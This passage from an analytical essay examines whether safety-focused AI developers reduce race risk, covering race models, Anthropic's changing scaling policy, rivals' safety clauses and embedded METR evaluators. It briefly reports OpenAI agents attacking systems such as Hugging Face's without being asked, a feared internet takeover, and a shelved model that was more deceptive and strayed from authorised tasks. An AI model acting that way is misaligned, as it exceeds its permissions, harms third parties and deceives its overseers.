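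The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic's policy described in detail the role of a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score on this item was zero. Appointing someone costs much less than delaying a model, so on Karnofsky's account this practice should have spread. Some companies may have such an executive without mentioning the role in their policies. But a company may resist even a cheap practice if it gives somebody the power to say no to the chief executive.

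Companies can also copy each other's weaker safety policies. Stelling and colleagues found that some policies had weakened over time. They also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, a practice that could lower everyone's standards. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that promised a safety policy in Seoul, or signed up later, but had not published one by late 2025, including Mistral in France and 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose open-weight models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, appear there as neither publishers nor signatories. A company that doesn't compete with Anthropic for recruits or cautious customers has little reason to match its practices. The race to the top therefore has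 the least effect on some of the developers whose existence is supposed to justify a careful competitor's entry.

### How safer alternatives became new racers

OpenAI began as a careful entrant too. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain its founders' plans. In the email that proposed beating Google to AI, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and promised that it would support all regulation. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". By November 2015 he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

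The founders also planned to compete. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He proposed paying everyone $100,000 to $200,000 more a year, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000. According to Altman, the recruits joked that DeepMind's offers lacked "do the right thing". Amodei describes this effect, in which a company's principles attract talent, but in 2015 it drew researchers to a new competitor and made researchers more expensive for everyone.

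Within a month, a correspondent whose name is omitted from the published emails warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. His reply addressed the danger of giving the technology away but not of hurrying its development.

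In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of creating a powerful AI would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This may be sensible for a single company, but if every company does it, each will race against rivals that are slower than it thinks. OpenAI's founders shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship", according to a message in Tech Emails, an archive of exhibits from the lawsuit.

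OpenAI soon produced competitors. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to DW's account of the lawsuit. Amodei and several colleagues left in late 2020 to found Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Some of the founders had led the training of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, a collection of public notes, quotes a 2022 interview in which Amodei says his group was already betting on "scaling plus safety" at OpenAI. From the start, Anthropic planned to build systems that were more capable as well as more reliable.

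Other founders followed, including Musk, who started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which is named for its goal. The Verge Today's *Altman takes stand elon musk openai trial* (2026) mentions Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer. Some founders had motives besides safety, and some would have worked on AI anyway, perhaps at Google. But OpenAI gave them experience, reputations and investors' attention, so one safer alternative made it easier to start the next. Musk accused OpenAI in court of abandoning its mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with Altman, but the verdict could not settle whether the world would have been safer without OpenAI.

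### Two weeks in November 2022

A Reuters investigation into the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that Anthropic sped up the launch of ChatGPT, the most important product launch in the field, while it was still keeping Claude for research. The investigation was published in June 2026 and reprinted by Inside Retail. Four people familiar with the matter said that Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and told his staff to rush out a competing product. One of them remembered a sudden two-week deadline, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

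OpenAI was already working on chat assistants, and its managers had at one point considered launching one in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. If the sources are right, the rumour brought ChatGPT's launch forward by up to four months.

Other evidence fits a hurried decision. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes article saying that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT because its staff were unimpressed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without telling the board. But none of this confirms that Altman acted because of Anthropic. Reuters relied on anonymous sources' memories of events more than three years earlier, and it published them while the two companies were competing to sell shares to the public.

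If the story is true, Anthropic delayed the race by holding Claude back, even though its existence sped the race up. Anthropic had a chatbot by the spring of 2022, and releasing it that summer could have started the boom several months before ChatGPT did. But if Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023.

The effects spread beyond the two companies. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* reports that ChatGPT probably pushed others to release products, and that Google launched its Bard chatbot in March 2023. That month, Anthropic launched Claude and wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, although if Reuters' sources are right, it had already helped to cause this.

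Launching earlier isn't necessarily more dangerous. OpenAI would say that ChatGPT gave the public and governments more time to adapt, and the underlying technology already existed. But ChatGPT's success also attracted money and talent that probably led to more powerful models sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic kept responding to each other's advances. According to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them, and OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic improved Claude Code in late 2025.

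### What an extra team does in a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between *n* teams to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

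Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have the same level of safety and one of them reduces its level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than letting a rival win. But its AI is now more dangerous. That matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, at

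*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Adding a team makes every team less careful, because each is now less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

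| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

A newcomer increases the risk in every column. But a newcomer can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 4, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

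AI companies publish test scores and can try each other's products, so the real race is probably closest to the last column. In that column, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 0.5, cutting its lead from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. A close second is therefore dangerous even if it never wins. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. In this model, that position puts the most pressure on the leader to cut safety.

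However, the leader cuts safety only because the second team would cut its own to overtake it. If the leader were sure that a careful second team would never do this, it could ignore that team and worry about the next one. A careful company's effect on the race therefore depends on whether its competitors believe its promises to stay careful.

The model also leaves out everything Amodei hopes for, because no team can teach the others to be safer at lower cost. But its measure of enmity, *e*, can capture some of the effect of good relations. When nobody knows any capability, a fourth team does not raise the risk if its arrival reduces *e* from 0.5 to 0.375. The history of AI companies suggests that new entrants increase enmity instead. OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind, and many of OpenAI's employees saw the founding of Anthropic as a rebuke to Altman. At a summit in India in February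 2026, the prime minister asked the technology executives on stage to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, refused.

### A race between two players

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps, in which developers can copy the most successful strategy. Those who skip safety move *v* times as fast but risk a setback in which they lose everything. When the race is short and the prize is large, developers are collectively better off developing safely if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the chance of a setback is between the two thresholds, developers skip safety even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

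The Anh Han and Elias Fernández Domingos then tested people's behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as two companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, far more than either could earn in the rounds, and tied players split it.

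A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk made no significant difference. If an opponent plays Safe for nine rounds, a player can win the whole prize instead of half by choosing Unsafe once, which carries only a 10% risk even in the 90% version.

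The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, although this result was only just statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

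These patterns partly support both sides of the argument. If players copy each other, a careful company can encourage care as well as suffer from others' carelessness. But players who fall behind take more risks, so a careful company that gets ahead may make its rivals more reckless. This is close to the downside that Amodei admits.

The evidence is thin. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not show what caused what. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a third joins.

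### Would rivals slow down if a careful company left?

Karnofsky rejects the assumption behind these models, shared by many critics, that AI companies would all like to go slowly and race only because the others do. He agrees that if this were true, joining the race would be wrong in the way that littering is. But he thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and don't want to slow down. He says they would be delighted if Anthropic left, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier.

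He concedes that progress would slow if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, because some talented people would stop working on more capable AI, but he expects the slowdown to be slight. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but thinks the loss of safety-minded people would do more harm than the extra time would do good.

Karnofsky acknowledges that he has a large personal stake in this question, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Although his stake doesn't justify dismissing his argument, it is a reason to want evidence about how rivals behave. That evidence is mixed.

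He is surely right that some developers would carry on, but a company may slow down just because it feels less rushed, even if it doesn't fear AI. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI was in no hurry to release a chatbot until it heard about Anthropic's, and it could have launched four months later without anyone there becoming more worried about safety. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases something new, people expect the other to follow soon, so without Anthropic, OpenAI would have one fewer reason to hurry.

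The answer may also have changed since 2022. When few companies had a good chatbot, one more could greatly affect the pace. By 2025 OpenAI was also competing with Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers, so Anthropic's departure would have relieved less of the pressure on OpenAI.

Leaving the race also does not undo the effects of joining it. Anthropic's rivals would keep the investors, staff and habits they acquired while competing with it. Karnofsky could therefore be right that Anthropic should stay, even if founding it made the world less safe. For a company still deciding whether to enter, the history of OpenAI and Anthropic is more relevant than his argument about leaving.

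### Adding up the risks

A careful frontier developer adds some risk of its own, so it lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from its competitors by more than it adds. Suppose there are three developers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that all risks are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the total risk is 14.3%. If a fourth developer enters with a risk of only 2% and the others stay the same, the chance of no catastrophe becomes 0.95³ × 0.98. The total risk rises to 16.0%, even though the newcomer is less than half as dangerous as any of its rivals.

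The newcomer breaks even only if its example cuts each rival's risk by about one eighth, from 5% to about 4.4%, or cuts a single rival's risk to about 3.1%. As a rough rule, when risks are small, the reductions in rivals' risks must add up to more than the newcomer's own risk. The total needed here is about two percentage points, so a careful company that can influence more rivals needs to change each one less.

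A one-eighth cut seems possible, since a single good safety technique might achieve it if every company used it. But the newcomer may also make everyone hurry. If that raises each rival's risk to 5.5%, the newcomer's example has to bring it down to 4.4%, a cut of about one fifth. Nobody has measured either effect, so a company that is confident of the outcome is relying mostly on judgement.

The risks are probably not independent either, because companies use similar methods and may fail for the same reasons. If the newcomer's AI would cause a catastrophe only in situations where a rival's AI would cause one anyway, its entry adds nothing to the total risk. Sharing safety techniques makes this overlap more likely, because companies that rely on the same techniques may share the same blind spots.

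The same calculation applies to Karnofsky's question about leaving the race. Suppose the careful company's influence has reduced its three rivals' risks to 4% each, making the total risk 13.3%. If it leaves and they return to 5%, the total rises to 14.3%, and Karnofsky is right that it should stay. But if they keep the safer methods, the total falls to 11.5%. Rivals would probably keep using published techniques after the company left, while pressure from recruits and customers might not last, so the more the company has achieved through publication, the less reason it has to stay.

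Entry looks much better if the newcomer replaces a rival. With two developers at 5% and one at 2%, the total risk is 11.6%, compared with the original 14.3%, even if the newcomer doesn't influence the other developers. George the chemist does this when he takes the only post and so keeps the zealot out. Such replacement is rare among AI companies, because a rival that loses customers or staff usually continues operating, as OpenAI did after Anthropic's founders left.

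Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its directors spoke briefly with Anthropic's Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. If OpenAI had been one of the developers at 5% and the merged company had kept Anthropic's 2%, the total in this example would have fallen from 16.0% to 11.6%. Altman returned within days, and news of the proposal infuriated many of OpenAI's employees.

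## What careful AI developers promise, and whether they keep to it

The newcomer in these examples poses a 2% risk only as long as it stays careful. If it joins three rivals at 5% each and competition gradually makes it as dangerous as they are, the total risk is 18.5%, compared with 14.3% if it had never entered. Consumer products have the same problem. The chatbot that harms 4 users in 100,000, compared with its rival's 10, reduces harm if more than 40% of its users come from that rival. If there is a one-in-four chance that its maker will let it become as harmful as the rival, the expected harm is 5.5 in 100,000 and the threshold rises to 55%.

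### Why a company's own word is weak evidence

Most frontier developers promise to be careful, usually in a frontier safety policy. But a promise is evidence of care only to the extent that careless companies are less likely to make it. Suppose half of all developers will stay careful, and that 95% of those and 80% of the others publish a policy. A company that has published one then has about a 54% chance of staying careful, up from 50%. An action that costs a company money can be stronger evidence. If 60% of the companies that will stay careful would at some point delay a valuable product, and only 10% of the others would, then a company that has delayed one has about an 86% chance of staying careful, up from the same 50%.

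A company can also be sincere and wrong. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. When people learned their role before reading the papers, each side tended to predict a judgment in its own favour, even though they were paid for accurate predictions, and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when people learned their role only after reading. An AI company's founders are in the same position as the people who learned their role first, because they know which side they are on before they read any evidence about whether their company should exist.

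Selection adds to this bias. Suppose ten groups of researchers each consider founding a careful AI company. None would be safer than the existing companies, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be. If only the groups that reach this conclusion go ahead, two companies open on average, and nobody hears from the groups that judged correctly. The founders' confidence that they are the safer alternative is then worthless as evidence, even if they are honest.

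### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help with biological weapons, for example, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Rules fixed in advance leave less room for self-serving judgement later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy's central sentence, which said the scheme implied a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards.

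GovAI explains in a footnote that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

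Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March the company dropped a requirement to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May it decided that its third safety level need not guard against model theft by some further kinds of insider. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic put the third level into effect for the first time later that month, and people are likely to wonder why it relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

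The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the promise before the promise had been tested.

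Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons when it announced the change. First, its models had approached the danger thresholds without clearly crossing them, so it could not persuade others that the danger had arrived. In biology, for example, the models passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

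Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals, and grades its progress on them. It recommends protection against theft by states but does not promise it. GovAI points out that the new policy reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but now it begins with weaker ones and must strengthen them only if rivals do so or it has a clear lead.

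### When Anthropic has promised to wait

Appendix A of version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. The first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
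|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
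| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | Nothing specific | It would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row is not in the appendix. It describes the situation the other three rows leave out, in which careless rivals are close behind. Developers use the safer-alternative argument in this situation, and Anthropic says it must build because of such rivals. But Anthropic offers only the general statement in the right-hand column, which doesn't promise any particular level of care.

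The first row resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the strongest team uses its lead to take more safety precautions and takes fewer as the second team catches up. The second row requires good evidence about every serious competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to stop it from applying. If four competitors are close and each independently has a 70% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four are is only 24%. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

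Anthropic also judges whether a model is highly capable, and it has found that threshold hard to define. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. By July, Anthropic had clarified that a dramatic speedup in research from AI tools would not meet the test if other sources of progress slowed and the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic wants to detect when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and a steady pace could be a reason to think this hasn't happened yet. But under this definition, a company could rely on AI for most of its research without triggering either of the first two commitments.

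Anthropic has extra duties if it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and defends going ahead partly because others would impose that risk anyway. It must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe what it gains by continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to use the safer-alternative argument quietly, but they do not limit how much risk it can justify.

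### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has an equivalent clause, which allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

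Google DeepMind committed to less in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant company adopted them. It also said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not promise to announce a decision made on that basis or to remain more careful than the least careful company.

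The main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes a safeguard, while Anthropic must adopt its stricter safeguards only if there is strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. If nobody can tell how careful a rival is, which is common, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place and Anthropic's stricter ones never become compulsory. But once a reckless company has released a dangerous model, OpenAI need only stay somewhat safer than that company, provided it believes the extra risk is small, so the ratchet applies again with the worst competitor as the baseline.

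### The dispute over version 3

GovAI's two analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, began with a negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options:

- It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, at the cost of falling behind.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to claim that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't.
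- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks, which is what it did and what they prefer.

Their argument about incentives also applies to the old thresholds. If a company must pay for very expensive safeguards or stop once it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to admit it. When crossing the threshold has milder consequences, the company can be more candid about it.

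But GovAI thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and breaking the commitment when it applied would have caused a scandal. Anthropic can now admit to high risk in a Risk Report and defend the release without causing the same reaction. GovAI also argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was. Anthropic could have made firmer promises about things within its control, such as minimum spending on safety. It will in effect be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

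Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but objects that people had relied on the old promise. In 2023, when a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Critics of the company softened because of such assurances, and some people relied on them when deciding where to work. Hubinger answers that he said only what the conditions were, not that Anthropic would never change them.

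Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has replaced its commitments with statements of intent, and that outsiders can only choose whether to trust its leaders. He fears the company could excuse almost any risk by pointing to a worse competitor. He sees this as part of a pattern, because employees had earlier told people that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replies that companies know too little to choose binding rules wisely, and that some of the old rules turned out to be mistakes. He has a point, because a bad rule can be worse than none. It might lead a company to spend a year on an obsolete safeguard while neglecting a more urgent danger. Mowshowitz and even Habryka accept that Anthropic should not have paused merely because an unworkable document required it.

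Neither side expected Anthropic to pause for long under the old policy, and both prefer candour to pretence. But Mowshowitz's evidence matters more to the safer-alternative argument than GovAI's approval of the new text. In 2023 the pause commitment was a large part of the answer to anyone who asked why a company that feared AI should be allowed to build it. Less than two and a half years later, the company withdrew the commitment before it had become hard to keep. Anthropic may well have been right to withdraw it, but that doesn't help anyone who accepted the company's entry because of the promise.

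Mowshowitz promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and lost something important as a result, he would say publicly that he had been wrong.

### The restraint of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought that a more capable group that behaved as badly might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

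On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably its behaviour follows human intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic had paused some model launches and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. None of the situations in Appendix A obviously required any of this, so Anthropic went beyond its written promises.

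Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and with it much of the progress toward dangerous capabilities.

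Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because delaying a product may lose its developer a lot of money even if it gains the world almost no time. By the model's estimates, the 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants to make law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on many assumptions about how AI improves AI.

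The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's character than of the world's safety, but it is imperfect evidence even of character. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether outsiders could tell a real pause from a natural gap, in which the company had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replies that if such a public claim were false, somebody inside the company would be tempted to expose it.

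It is also unclear how much the announcement hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, states that Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay. The rise may have had another cause, but investors did not punish the company. If they reward such announcements, more careless companies will make them. In the earlier example, if 40% of careless companies would delay a product instead of 10%, seeing a delay raises the chance that a company will stay careful to only 60%.

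OpenAI showed similar restraint. Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay was short, but the company gave up a finished product because of a failure it had stated, which outsiders can understand more easily than a postponed training run. If OpenAI too holds back models that fail safety tests, the difference in care between it and Anthropic is too small to support the safer-alternative argument, at least on this occasion.

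### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei made one immediate promise, to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details.

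According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

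This is useful even to readers who don't suspect Anthropic of lying. The company preferred to be under the limit and read 1.97 as less than two, which is the sort of judgement Babcock and Loewenstein's participants made. An outsider with access to the numbers noticed that reading.

The public still has to take much of what METR says on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A careful company has good reason to do this, but readers then can't check the conclusion. METR's right to reveal that something is missing, and whether it mattered, partly remedies this.

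In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued before the evaluators arrived that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. It also worked from a building that housed some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Above all, METR has only the powers Anthropic gives it, and Anthropic can take them back, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

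The most serious criticism concerns METR's authority. The disagreement over the August report suggests the evaluators are willing to contradict their host in public, but they could not have stopped a launch. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way of paying for them. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a finding that slows the industry.

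### Those who left, and those who stayed

Some people who know these companies well think nobody should rely on them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called its culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to.

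On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Karnofsky had already argued that such departures would do more harm than good.

MacAskill's subtraction helps show where the disagreement lies. If one safety researcher leaves, the company may hire somebody slightly less concerned about safety, and little changes. If many leave at once, the company may be unable to replace them, so a public appeal to a whole profession can work even when a single resignation wouldn't. People who leave can also apply the pressure that Amodei describes in hiring, by saying which missing practice made them leave.

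But the companies' promises also depend on the people who stay. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections work only if some readers of the report would object. If everyone who shares Bengio's fears left, the company would lose their labour and its most critical readers.

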